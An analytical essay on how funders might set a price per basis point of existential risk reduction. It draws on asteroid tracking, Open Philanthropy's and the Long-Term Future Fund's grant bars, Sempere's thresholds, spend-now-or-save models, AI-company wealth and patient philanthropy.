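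A price inferred this way is also easy to mistake for evidence of what money can achieve. In a later dispute about longtermism on the EA Forum, an author used $100 million per basis point as the cost of preventing existential risk in general. A critic objected that the figure was a proposed funding threshold, not a measured cost.

### What asteroid tracking implies

Governments have bought some existential risk reduction too, and asteroids are the easiest case because astronomers can estimate the risk from past impacts. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, noted that about $100 million of spending on asteroid tracking had eliminated most of the expected losses from impacts large enough to wreck civilisation. The commenter thought that, generously, this might have removed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, or a hundredth of a basis point:

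$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion per basis point

The risk estimate is plausible. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. Tracking removes most of that risk if, as the commenter assumed, people would mobilise to divert any such asteroid they found. One in a million was a generous figure, so the true price was probably higher than $10 billion per basis point. At that rate, eliminating a 9% risk of extinction would be worth at least $9 trillion.

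Chevalier's figure of $25 billion per basis point for American planetary defence is only weak confirmation, because the two calculations have little in common. Her cost is 30 times as high because it includes much more than tracking, and her risk reduction is 12 times as large because she counts any impact that would devastate the United States. The prices are close mainly because these differences nearly cancel out.

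Tracking also helps protect cities from smaller asteroids and produces useful science. If governments would have paid $90 million for those benefits alone, they paid only $10 million to reduce extinction risk, or $1 billion per basis point. There is no sign that they apply the same price to other risks. The spending shows that a government can be persuaded to pay billions of dollars per basis point for a small, well-understood programme, but not that it has a bar of $10 billion.

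The commenter used the example to argue that national governments and large foundations would probably act long before a risk reached the level at which a very demanding donor would. The commenter compared such a donor to someone who would give to malaria relief only if each dollar prevented at least 1,000 cases. Because the Gates Foundation and GiveWell already fund malaria work, that person would never find anything to support. A philanthropist with a strict bar should therefore expect others to take the cheapest and most obvious opportunities, and may do better by looking for ones that others have overlooked.

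### What Open Philanthropy said in 2023

A funder could avoid this guesswork by publishing its bar. Open Philanthropy came closest in January 2023. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed another large source of money, and a fall in Meta's share price had reduced Open Philanthropy's own funds. It had then paused most new grants for reducing existential risk while it decided how much to raise its bar. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), by Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, explains how it set the new bar.

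Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly all the grants in these areas from the previous 18 months, along with some by funders connected to FTX. If they could make only one of two grants, the one they would choose ranked higher. They sometimes split a grant, since the first $1 million might be much more useful than the next. They then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with what Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its money had to last 20 to 50 years. Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund tier five under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

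About 40% of its recent spending in these areas would have qualified for the top four tiers and about 70% for the top five. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate. On the earlier logarithmic curve, the price of the last basis point rises almost in proportion to spending once spending is large, so keeping only the best 55% of grants would lower the bar by roughly 45%. The bar could have fallen from $200 million per basis point to $110 million, or from $2 billion to $1.1 billion, because a ranking doesn't show the dollar level.

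Karnofsky agreed that the last-dollar rule would be the ideal method. Under this rule, Open Philanthropy would estimate the value per dollar of each grant, perhaps using the reduction in existential risk, and compare it with the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results had never been convincing enough to override more informal judgements. Two years after Cotra's interview, Open Philanthropy was still not using a price per basis point to choose its grants.

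Readers asked the funder to publish the tiers. One, who worked on starting new charities, said it was much harder to tell whether a biosecurity organisation would get funding than a global health one, and that this made people hesitate to start biosecurity organisations. Several grantees offered to have their own tiers made public. Others replied that people would treat the tiers as ratings of whole organisations, and that staff had compiled them so quickly that a grant could be one tier too high or too low.

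### Scores at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund published a numerical bar in 2023, but on its own scoring scale. A fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add their scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold rose as money became scarcer relative to good applications.

| Period | Threshold | Six-month budget it roughly corresponded to |
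|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | $5 million |
| After July 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million |

Zhang, who had popularised the price per basis point, co-wrote this explanation and was now helping to run a fund that did not use that measure. The managers scored applications to decide whether they passed, not to track expected cost-effectiveness, so a grant with a score of 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one with a score of 2.

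The Long-Term Future Fund described fictional grants, based on real applications, to show donors what more money would buy. With $5 million for six months, it might pay a recent machine learning graduate $75,000 to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations for nine months. With $10 million, it might spend $2,000 to send a student to present a paper that the fund's managers did not find especially important. In November 2023, the fund published more fictional examples, this time of grants it had very narrowly rejected. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, also from the fund, later added cases that had narrowly passed.

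Grants this close to the line are ideal for inferring a bar, but someone still has to estimate how much they reduce existential risk. If the $75,000 grant removes a tenth of a microdoom, the implied price is $75 million per basis point, and if it removes a hundredth, the price is $750 million. Nobody can tell from the grant's description which estimate is right.

The fund's managers acknowledged that this analysis was missing. In a late 2024 appeal for donations, the Long-Term Future Fund argued that it needed well over $1 million a year, since $1 million paid for only about ten years of one person's work. It said a complete case for donating would require looking at its marginal grants, analysing their cost-effectiveness or comparing them directly with other opportunities. At $100 million per basis point, those ten years of work would have to reduce existential risk by one microdoom in total.

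The managers had about $3.7 million left when they closed the fund in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says their distribution plan let them spend it all without significantly lowering their bar. Up to three-quarters would go to existing applicants and to projects funded through Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank projects and funders choose whose rankings to follow. The rest would go to the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives that fund's typical grant sizes but no minimum cost-effectiveness.

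### Coefficient Giving's bar in 2026

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has continued to refer to a bar without publishing a figure. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It had removed steps from its approval process, especially for grants clearly above its bar, but still expected to decline many good proposals. Its *Request for proposals biosecurity* (2026) warns that late applicants would face a high bar.

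The growth in spending does not show whether the bar has become more lenient. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation's largest funder, Good Ventures, was eager to give faster, and that staff were finding a growing number of compelling opportunities. More money would raise the price of the last basis point bought, while better projects would lower it. Staff time also limited how many grants they could make, so some projects may have gone unfunded even though they were cheap enough to meet the bar.

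If the risk from AI is 10% and spending $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, the average price is $100 million per basis point, and Coefficient Giving's bar is probably higher. At Cotra's $20 billion per basis point, $1 billion would remove only a twentieth of a basis point. Coefficient Giving has not said which figure is closer to its own expectations.

Global health funders are more open about their standards. GiveWell reports that in November 2025 it set its threshold at eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark, so applicants and other donors can check a project against it. Cotra had described the same contrast inside Open Philanthropy, where global health staff could compare hundreds of possible causes by calculating how many lives each would improve per dollar. The existential risk staff often dealt with problems that only about ten people in the world were working on, and they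 put most of their effort into persuading others that the work was worth doing.

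## Bounds from total money and total risk

Inferring a bar from past grants requires an estimate of what each grant achieved. A cruder method needs only the total money available for reducing existential risk and the size of that risk:

price per basis point = total money / (10,000 × total risk)

Dividing $50 billion by Ord's risk of 1 in 6, or 1,667 basis points, gives an average price of $30 million per basis point. According to *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, the friend whom Zhang consulted in 2021 started this way, then applied a discount to turn the average price into a marginal one. Zhang does not give the friend's inputs, but with the ones above, the marginal price would be $100 million if the next dollar reduced risk 30% as much as the average dollar.

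### A minimum of $5.4 million

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere uses the same division to set a minimum willingness to pay. If the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and eliminated the risk, that would be a good outcome, so they should be willing to pay at least the resulting price per basis point.

Sempere put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion. The low end reflects Open Philanthropy's fortune of around $10 billion, only part of which would go to existential risk, and the high end allows for other funders. Sempere's subjective estimate of the risk was 7% to 30% over roughly the next hundred years. The midpoints are $9 billion and 18.5%:

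$9 billion / 1,850 = $4.9 million per basis point

Sempere's simulation gives a mean of $5.4 million, a median of $4.2 million, and a range of $1.49 million to $13.2 million. Dividing the least money by the greatest risk gives $1 million, and dividing the most money by the smallest risk gives $21 million. The simulated range is narrower because such extreme combinations are rare.

Sempere's minimum is the least a funder should be willing to pay, $5.4 million per basis point, though the funder's actual limit may be much higher. It is the hardest of Sempere's thresholds for a project to meet, because the project must cost no more than this amount. A project that costs $3 million per basis point meets it, and Sempere advises funding such a project enthusiastically. One that costs $50 million per basis point might still be worth funding.

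The test also has a simpler form. Suppose a project costs c and removes a fraction f of the total risk R, and funders have M dollars altogether. The project meets the minimum if

c / (10,000 × f × R) ≤ M / (10,000 × R)

which simplifies to c/M ≤ f. In other words, the project's share of the money must be no larger than its share of the risk. If funders have $9 billion, a $9 million project passes if it removes at least a thousandth of all existential risk. Since R cancels out, people who disagree about how large the risk is can still agree on whether the project passes.

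Few published estimates are this favourable. A reader of SoGive's *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* thought that work to slow down AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point. Sempere also quotes the default settings of a model by Rethink Priorities, a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts them to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. Those figures would meet the minimum, but the conversion appears to be wrong, because 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, which gives $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

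### What if the money can't remove all the risk?

Nobody should expect $9 billion to eliminate existential risk. This makes the minimum less useful, but it remains a minimum. Suppose the money removes only a tenth of an 18.5% risk. Funders then get 185 basis points at an average of $49 million each. If every basis point costs more than the one before, the last costs more than the average, so the bar is above $49 million. The general rule is:

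cost of the last basis point ≥ average cost ≥ total money / (10,000 × total risk)

These three numbers can differ widely. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, $9 billion removes 230 basis points at an average of $39 million each, and the last basis point costs $100 million, about 20 times the $4.9 million minimum. A funder that treated the minimum as the most it would pay per basis point would reject every project on that curve, since even the first basis point costs $10 million.

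The gap is smaller in Skade's guesses from the forum thread. Dividing his $50 billion by the full 17% risk gives $29 million per basis point, compared with his average of $71 million and his marginal price of $154 million.

As Sempere acknowledges, the minimum fails if funders have more money than they need to eliminate the risk. If $4 billion would be enough, a funder with $9 billion would have no reason to pay $4.9 million for a basis point that a cheaper project could remove.

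### How the minimum changes with money and risk

Sempere's minimum rises in proportion to the money available and falls in proportion to the risk.

| Total money | 1% risk | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| $9 billion | $90 million | $9 million | $3 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $50 million | $17 million |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | $67 million |

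Someone who thinks the total risk is 1% should accept a price per basis point ten times as high as someone who thinks it is 10%, because there are a tenth as many basis points to buy with the same money. The higher price doesn't make projects easier to justify, because a project that removes a thousandth of the total risk also removes a tenth as many basis points. A funder with $9 billion could spend up to $9 million on that project in either case.

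### A maximum of $3 billion

Sempere's upper threshold is based on the most that humanity could spend. If an asteroid were heading directly for Earth, the whole world might cooperate to deflect it. Sempere imagines spending ten years of the world's entire output, at about $100 trillion a year. That comes to $1,000 trillion, or $100 billion per basis point if the spending reduces existential risk from 100% to zero.

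Sempere does not expect the same cooperation against powerful AI, pandemics or nuclear war. For these risks, the largest effort Sempere can imagine is a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, pays each of them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero.

The top of each range is ten times the bottom, so the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together. This gives about 32 million people, $63,000 a year and 16 years:

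32 million × $63,000 × 16 = $32 trillion

Dividing by 10,000 gives $3.2 billion per basis point, which matches Sempere's median. The mean is $6.6 billion, and the range is $400 million to $23 billion. Using ordinary midpoints would have given about $17 billion instead of $3.2 billion.

Sempere argues that a project which costs more per basis point than this threshold could not scale up to solve the problem even if all of humanity supported it. At $10 billion per basis point, for example, removing all 10,000 basis points of risk would cost $100 trillion, three times as much as the giant project. Sempere considers this a strong warning of gross inefficiency, or a sign that the donor has fallen for a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to justify almost any payment. The threshold is meant for rejecting such projects quickly.

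The maximum is about 600 times the minimum, so these bounds don't narrow the price much. All the 2021 forum prices based on judging grants, from $25 million to $1 billion, fall between them.

### How firm is the maximum?

$32 trillion spread over 16 years is about 2% of world output a year. This may be less than people would pay in an emergency, since Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic. Jones suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified against a 1% risk of death over two decades, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. If the whole world spent that much for 20 years, the total would be $100 trillion.

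The maximum also depends on the assumption that catastrophe is otherwise certain. If the risk is instead 18.5%, a project can remove at most 1,850 basis points. The last column below shows the cost per basis point if the project still needed the same amount of money.

| Effort | Total cost | Price per bp, starting from 100% risk | Price per bp, starting from 18.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of each of Sempere's ranges | $1 trillion | $100 million | $540 million |
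| Middle of each range | $32 trillion | $3.2 billion | $17 billion |
| 5% of world output for 20 years | $100 trillion | $10 billion | $54 billion |
| All world output for 10 years | $1,000 trillion | $100 billion | $540 billion |

People would probably spend less on a smaller risk, which would lower the figures in the last column. But there's no reason to expect their spending to fall in exact proportion, so a maximum of $17 billion is about as defensible as one of $3.2 billion.

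With enough money and little enough risk, the minimum would exceed the maximum. If the risk is 1%, there are only 100 basis points to buy, so this happens at about $320 billion. A funder with more than that could pay $3.2 billion for each basis point and still have money left, in which case Sempere's minimum no longer applies.

### Does humanity's limit apply to a small donor?

Sempere concedes that a limit on what civilisation could spend does not logically limit what a much smaller donor should pay. A small community might coordinate more closely than the world does, or care more about the distant future. A donor with $10 million also isn't trying to pay for all 10,000 basis points, so they needn't refuse to buy one just because humanity couldn't afford them all at that price.

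A better argument is that returns diminish. The $3.2 billion figure is an average over the whole giant project, and the first basis points should be cheaper than the last. Small donors are buying near the start. On the earlier logarithmic curve, a basis point costs $3.2 billion only after funders have spent about $320 billion. A donor who finds nothing below $3.2 billion per basis point has probably overlooked better opportunities.

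This argument works only if the giant project could succeed. If $32 trillion would remove only a tenth of the risk, the average would be $32 billion per basis point, and even the cheapest basis point might cost more than $3.2 billion. Sempere keeps the threshold partly because he expects reasonable projects to be cheaper than this.

### Cheap projects that fail the test

NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began tracking near-Earth asteroids in 1996, is a useful test because it was cheap and effective. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a philosophy paper about the importance of the far future, puts the survey's cost at $71 million by 2012. By then, the survey had found over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide and, across more than 99% of the sky, all those at least ten kilometres wide.

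The paper assumes that an impact by one of the larger asteroids would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. The probability of such an impact in a century is about 1 in 1.5 million, according to Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* The reduction in extinction risk is therefore:

10,000 × (1 / 1.5 million) × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000033 basis points

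At $71 million, this is about $21 trillion per basis point, more than 6,000 times Sempere's maximum. Newberry estimates that spending had reached about $600 million by 2021, which raises the price to $180 trillion per basis point. Even if every such impact would cause extinction and a warning would always prevent it, the $71 million would come to $11 billion per basis point.

Asteroid tracking has such a high cost per basis point because there was very little risk to remove. The survey found nearly everything it was looking for, and according to Big Think, a few hundred million dollars was enough to manage the risk appropriately. Sempere's argument about scale does not explain the problem with this project, because nobody needs asteroid tracking to remove 10,000 basis points.

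A funder concerned only with existential risk should still have declined to fund the survey if it could buy risk reduction elsewhere at $3.2 billion per basis point. At that price, $71 million would remove 0.022 basis points, over 6,000 times as much as the survey did. The survey's low total cost does not justify funding it, because a funder that accepted many small projects at the survey's cost per basis point would spend a large sum for very little risk reduction.

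*The Case for Strong Longtermism* nevertheless uses the survey as an example of cost-effective spending. If the future will contain 10²⁴ people, every $100 spent on the survey saved 500 million lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 lives for malaria bednets. With only 10¹⁴ future people, it saved 0.05 lives, still twice as many as bednets. These results compare asteroid tracking with global health, not with cheaper ways to reduce existential risk.

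The survey's other benefits are enough for governments to justify its full $600 million cost without counting extinction. Newberry puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide at 1 in 5,000 per century and the expected death toll at 1.9 billion. If warning gives a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths, the survey saves 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $31,600 each. Governments commonly value a life at around $9 million. These benefits don't justify the full cost for a philanthropist who can save a life for $3,500, Newberry's figure for the best charities.

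The same distinction matters for much larger programmes. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* considers spending $250 billion to strengthen healthcare systems around the world, which it assumes would remove 1% of a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction from pandemics. That is about $55 trillion per basis point, also far above Sempere's maximum. But $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost range, and better healthcare would mostly benefit people in ordinary years and smaller outbreaks. Because the programme is very broad and wasn't designed to prevent extinction, a funder could reject it for that purpose and still find biosecurity projects that cost less per basis point than the maximum.

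## How the bar moves with money and future opportunities

The most a funder should pay for a basis point of existential risk reduction today depends on what the same money could buy later. The bars so far are for a funder who spends all their money at once, but a funder can also save. Saved money may grow, but it may also come too late to help, or be spent when basis points cost more.

### Spending now or saving

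A dollar spent today buys 1/p_now basis points, where p_now is today's price. A dollar saved grows to 1 + r dollars. With probability h, though, the funder never gets to use it, perhaps because a catastrophe comes first or because the decisive period for AI safety has passed. If the last basis point the funder buys later costs p_later, the saved dollar buys (1 + r)(1 − h)/p_later basis points in expectation. Spending now is at least as good when

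p_now ≤ p_later / ((1 + r)(1 − h))

With p_later at $500 million and r at 20%, the bar today is about $417 million if h is zero and about $595 million if h is 30%. The effects of r and h cancel when h is 16.7%, which leaves the bar at $500 million.

The rule takes p_later as given, but p_later depends on how much the funder saves, because a larger sum funds projects further down the list. A two-period example shows how to solve for both prices together. Each period has its own projects, which follow the earlier logarithmic curve, and the funder splits $10 billion between the periods to maximize the expected reduction in risk. The first row assumes that savings grow by 20% and h is zero, and each later row changes one assumption.

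| Case | Spent now | Bar now | Bar later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4.9 billion | $59 million | $71 million |
| New donors bring $5 billion later | $7.0 billion | $80 million | $96 million |
| Later projects remove twice as much risk | $2.9 billion | $39 million | $47 million |
| Savings double instead of growing by 20% | $4.75 billion | $57.5 million | $115 million |
| 30% chance that savings become useless | $6.0 billion | $70 million | $58 million |
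| A shortage of people halves what projects achieve now | $2.9 billion | $79 million | $95 million |

### Why each change moves the bar

New donors fund the cheapest basis points, which makes later ones more expensive. A funder who expects new donors should therefore spend more now and accept higher prices. If the new donors were going to bring $20 billion instead of $5 billion, the funder would spend all its money at once. Its bar would be $110 million per basis point because its money would run out at that price, although the rule would allow it to pay $175 million.

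Coefficient Giving is following this reasoning in global health. It expects considerably more funding in the coming years and wants to save lives now, while doing so costs less (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). It has committed a total of $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028.

A participant in an EA Forum discussion of very large projects expected the world to spend about $100 billion on existential risk over the next century whatever they did, so their own efforts would mainly add to that total. They guessed that the next $10 billion might reduce the risk by a percentage point, at $100 million per basis point, and that later money would achieve far less. Another participant replied that nobody understood the field well enough to be confident that the last dollars would achieve so little. If the last $1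 billion is equally likely to remove 10 basis points or 0.1, it removes about five in expectation, at roughly $200 million each.

Better future projects have the opposite effect from new donors, because they make saved money more valuable. One reason to expect them is that AI may soon do much of the research that people do now. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor discuss why donors might want to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. If a dollar buys as much safety research then as ten dollars buy today, saving could be worthwhile even with a substantial risk that the money will come too late. But some improvements will happen only if someone funds the preparatory research now.

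Investment returns affect the bar less than the rule implies. Raising r lowers the bar if p_later stays the same, but higher returns also give the funder more money later, so it will pay more for its last basis point then. On the logarithmic curve these effects nearly cancel, and a return of 100% lowers today's bar by only about $2 million. Returns a funder has already earned raise the bar because they are extra money.

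Short AI timelines raise h, since money left over after the decisive period may be useless. A funder with short timelines should therefore accept a higher price per basis point, but it should also expect slow projects to deliver fewer basis points. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety field in China, which would probably take a long time and so looks more valuable if powerful AI is further away. Detailed plans for using existing techniques look most valuable if powerful AI is close.

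A shortage of people raises the bar and reduces today's spending. In the last row of the table, each project achieves half as much now, so the funder keeps more money for later, when the shortage has ended. The extra savings push up the price of the last basis point bought later, which raises today's bar. If the shortage were permanent, the funder would have less reason to wait.

There are signs of such a shortage. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations. A funder can help end the shortage sooner by paying for training and new organisations before the rest of the money arrives. GiveDirectly is preparing for larger donations in this way. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive payments,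 so this year it raised investment to build a supply chain for many more phones.

### Does urgent work deserve a more lenient bar?

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after catastrophes such as nuclear war, objected in a comment when Grilo combined Open Philanthropy's last-dollar figure with prices for current grants. He also argued that urgent work deserves a more lenient bar. He reasoned that if a funder would eventually pay for a lasting project anyway, it should pay now so that the project reduces risk for longer. For work that would lose its value within a few years, he thought the last-dollar bar was right.

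The now-or-later rule supports part of this. Let c be a project's cost per basis point, and let f be the share of its benefit that waiting would lose. A funder that waits can still carry out the project later, for 1 − f of a basis point, and can spend the interest, r × c, on something else at p_later. Leaving h aside, acting now is better than waiting if

c ≤ f × p_later / r

With p_later at $500 million and r at 20%, a project that would lose 5% of its benefit if delayed is worth funding now only if it costs less than $125 million per basis point. If delay would lose 10% of the benefit, the limit is $250 million. If it would lose a sixth or more, the limit is the general bar of $417 million, because above that price the funder would do better to skip the project and save the money.

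Urgent work deserves a more lenient bar, but that bar should be the later price adjusted for returns and lost opportunities. If Open Philanthropy will spend its last dollar in 30 years, its savings grow by 3% a year after allowing for h, and the last basis point it buys will cost $20 billion, it can justify paying about $8.2 billion for a basis point today.

Work on a danger that could strike at any time is not necessarily urgent in this sense. Denkenberger thought the case was clearest for preparing for catastrophes that could happen in the next few years, such as nuclear war. But if a food plan reduces a steady risk over the next 50 years, delaying it a year loses only 2% of the benefit. If savings earn 5% a year, waiting a year is therefore better once the plan costs more than 40% of the later price. Denkenberger acknowledged that climate change was harder to judge, because most of the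 harm is about a century away but some chances to cut emissions will disappear sooner.

Grilo disagreed about the number. He thought money moves fairly freely between Open Philanthropy and other funders of long-term work, so the last dollar each spends should achieve about as much. He therefore attributed Open Philanthropy's figure mainly to caution.

Grilo estimated that the climate fund he analysed would cost about $1.6 billion per basis point, so the disagreement determines whether the fund meets the bar. It easily meets a bar of $8.2 billion. But if the last basis point will cost $1 billion, the same discounting gives a bar of about $410 million today, which the fund doesn't meet even if its work is urgent. Denkenberger's principle can therefore be right even if $20 billion is the wrong number to use with it.

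### Preparing projects that are too expensive today

Zhang supported early work on projects costing $1 billion per basis point partly because the bar might rise. He had recently come to believe that the people concerned with the long-term future had much more earning power than money, which suggested that a lot of money would arrive later.

A funder can calculate how much to spend on developing a project that may become worth funding later. Suppose a project could remove one basis point of risk for $1 billion, but only after several years of development. The bar is $300 million per basis point today and has a 25% chance of rising to $1.5 billion. If it rises, the project will achieve for $1 billion what would otherwise cost $1.5 billion, and the $500 million saved will buy another third of a basis point. A 25% chance of that gain is worth about 0.083 basis points, or $25 million at today's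 bar, so the funder should spend up to that much on development.

The $500 million saving occurs only if money has become plentiful, when each dollar buys a fifth as much risk reduction as it does today. Multiplying the saving by 25% would therefore have given a figure that is far too high, $125 million.

### From $50 billion in 2021 to the AI windfall

One participant in the 2021 thread thought a typical plan would spend 3% to 5% of the movement's assumed $50 billion each year, or $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, any bar a funder had set expecting FTX's money became too lenient.

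Giving has since grown well beyond its earlier level. According to Berger, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, up over 50%, with more than $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. These totals include global health and animal welfare as well as existential risk.

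The assets behind the giving are harder to establish. A $2 billion budget could be 10% of $20 billion or 5% of $40 billion. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit last year. GiveWell says that Good Ventures has more assets available. Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, quotes Tuna as saying that the couple are approaching a spend-down rate, at which their giving would use up their fortune.

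Much larger sums may come from people with shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) describes three sources of charitable money in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Source | Estimated value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company has announced no timetable |
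| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $76 billion at $95 a share | Many employees have to wait until spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the offer price of $83 | Up to a year after the listing, with some shares possibly free earlier |

The founders' pledge is not legally binding, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. No one has reserved a fixed share of the three sources for existential risk. Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing to compete for the money.

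OpenAI's foundation will be another large donor. Smith reports that one of its main areas is AI resilience, which overlaps with Coefficient Giving's work. Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the two companies' listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to about $40 billion, four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

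The effect on a bar from 2021 depends on how much of this money goes to existential risk and how quickly returns diminish. The table starts from a bar of $100 million per basis point with $50 billion available. It shows how the bar changes if the price of the last basis point is proportional to the money available, and if it is proportional to the square root of that money. Both cases assume that the available projects stay the same, and the 50% loss is hypothetical.

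| Money available | Bar, proportional | Bar, square root |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, as assumed in 2021 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $25 billion, after losing half | $50 million | $71 million |
| $87 billion, after adding 10% of $370 billion | $174 million | $132 million |
| $161 billion, after adding 30% of $370 billion | $322 million | $179 million |

Zhang asked for figures in 2021 dollars, so inflation raises them further. If prices have risen 20% since then, $100 million becomes $120 million before any other adjustment.

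Funders who can spend now should also consider the delay before the new money arrives. A safety organisation that could hire good people in January 2027 may not be able to get money from Anthropic's employees until spring. A funder with cash could pay for those months at a higher price than usual if the new donors are likely to take over the cost.

### What if AI shares crash?

A bar based on the new fortunes could soon be out of date. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that Claude had estimated 10%, and said their own guess would be higher if anything. Chen suspects that established funders such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are also heavily invested in AI. *The Next Web* raises the same problem for organisations such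 as Redwood Research, an AI safety group that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices.

If every funder owns the same shares, a dollar buys the most risk reduction after those shares have fallen. Suppose AI shares have a 90% chance of rising by half and a 10% chance of losing 80%, and the last basis point costs $800 million after a rise, when funders are rich, but $100 million after a crash. The shares' expected return is 37%, yet a billion dollars invested in them buys only 1.9 basis points in expectation, compared with 2.1 for a billion dollars held in cash at no interest. A funder that cares about the field's total impact should therefore sell some of its AI shares.

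Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might matter less because funding would be worth much less after it. If AI progress had stalled, there might be less urgent risk to remove. Raising the price of a basis point after a crash from $100 million to $400 million reverses the result, and the shares then buy 1.7 basis points, compared with 1.4 for cash. Whether to diversify therefore depends on whether a crash would lower the risk from AI or only reduce the money available to address it.

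### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell has developed the best-known argument for waiting, called patient philanthropy. He argues that a donor who cares equally about present and future generations can often do more good by investing for decades or centuries before giving.

For a single funder with a steady investment return r, a standard economic model gives the best share of its money to spend each year:

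spending share = r − (r − δ)/η

Here δ is the rate at which the funder discounts the future, including the annual chance that its money becomes useless. η measures how fast returns diminish, with η = 1 for logarithmic returns and η = ½ when impact grows with the square root of spending. With logarithmic returns, the share of its money the funder spends each year is δ, whatever the investment return. For example, a funder with a discount rate of 1% spends 1% a year.

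If impact grows with the square root of spending, the answer becomes more extreme. With an investment return of 5%, the funder with a 10% discount rate should spend 15% a year. For the funder with a 1% rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means the funder always gains by waiting longer.

Other donors strengthen the case for waiting. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, considers a patient funder who supports a public good alongside funders with different rates of time preference. That funder has to consider that if it gives now, the others may give less. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in many circumstances patient funders invest everything for a long time and leave current spending to impatient ones.

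In an EA Forum discussion, Trammell estimated that a perfectly patient donor should wait about 50 years before starting to spend if there is one other donor, equally rich and about as impatient as people usually are. A donor who wanted to raise human consumption in general would have to wait until they owned a large share of the world's wealth, which would take perhaps a thousand years. Trammell accepted that such a donor would probably never get that far, even though waiting still maximised expected welfare in the model.

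The Patient Philanthropy Fund put the idea into practice in 2021 with $1 million from donors including Tallinn, and hoped to raise $100 million. Trammell expected it to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding. Rojc's *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy"* (2021) called the fund somewhat superfluous, because foundations and wealthy donors already hold trillions of dollars that they could use in an emergency but often don't. This is a serious objection to saving for a crisis if other donors could afford to respond, but a weaker one if they would refuse.

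80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'* raises two further worries. Humanity may destroy itself before the donor spends the money (a high h in the now-or-later rule), and future people may be too rich to need it (a high p_later). In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor who immediately gives $10 billion to poor people, who then invest it themselves at 7% a year. If recipients can earn the same return as the donor, the donor gains little by investing on their behalf. The comparison is less useful for existential risk, because a donor can't give future people basis points of risk reduction to use when they choose.

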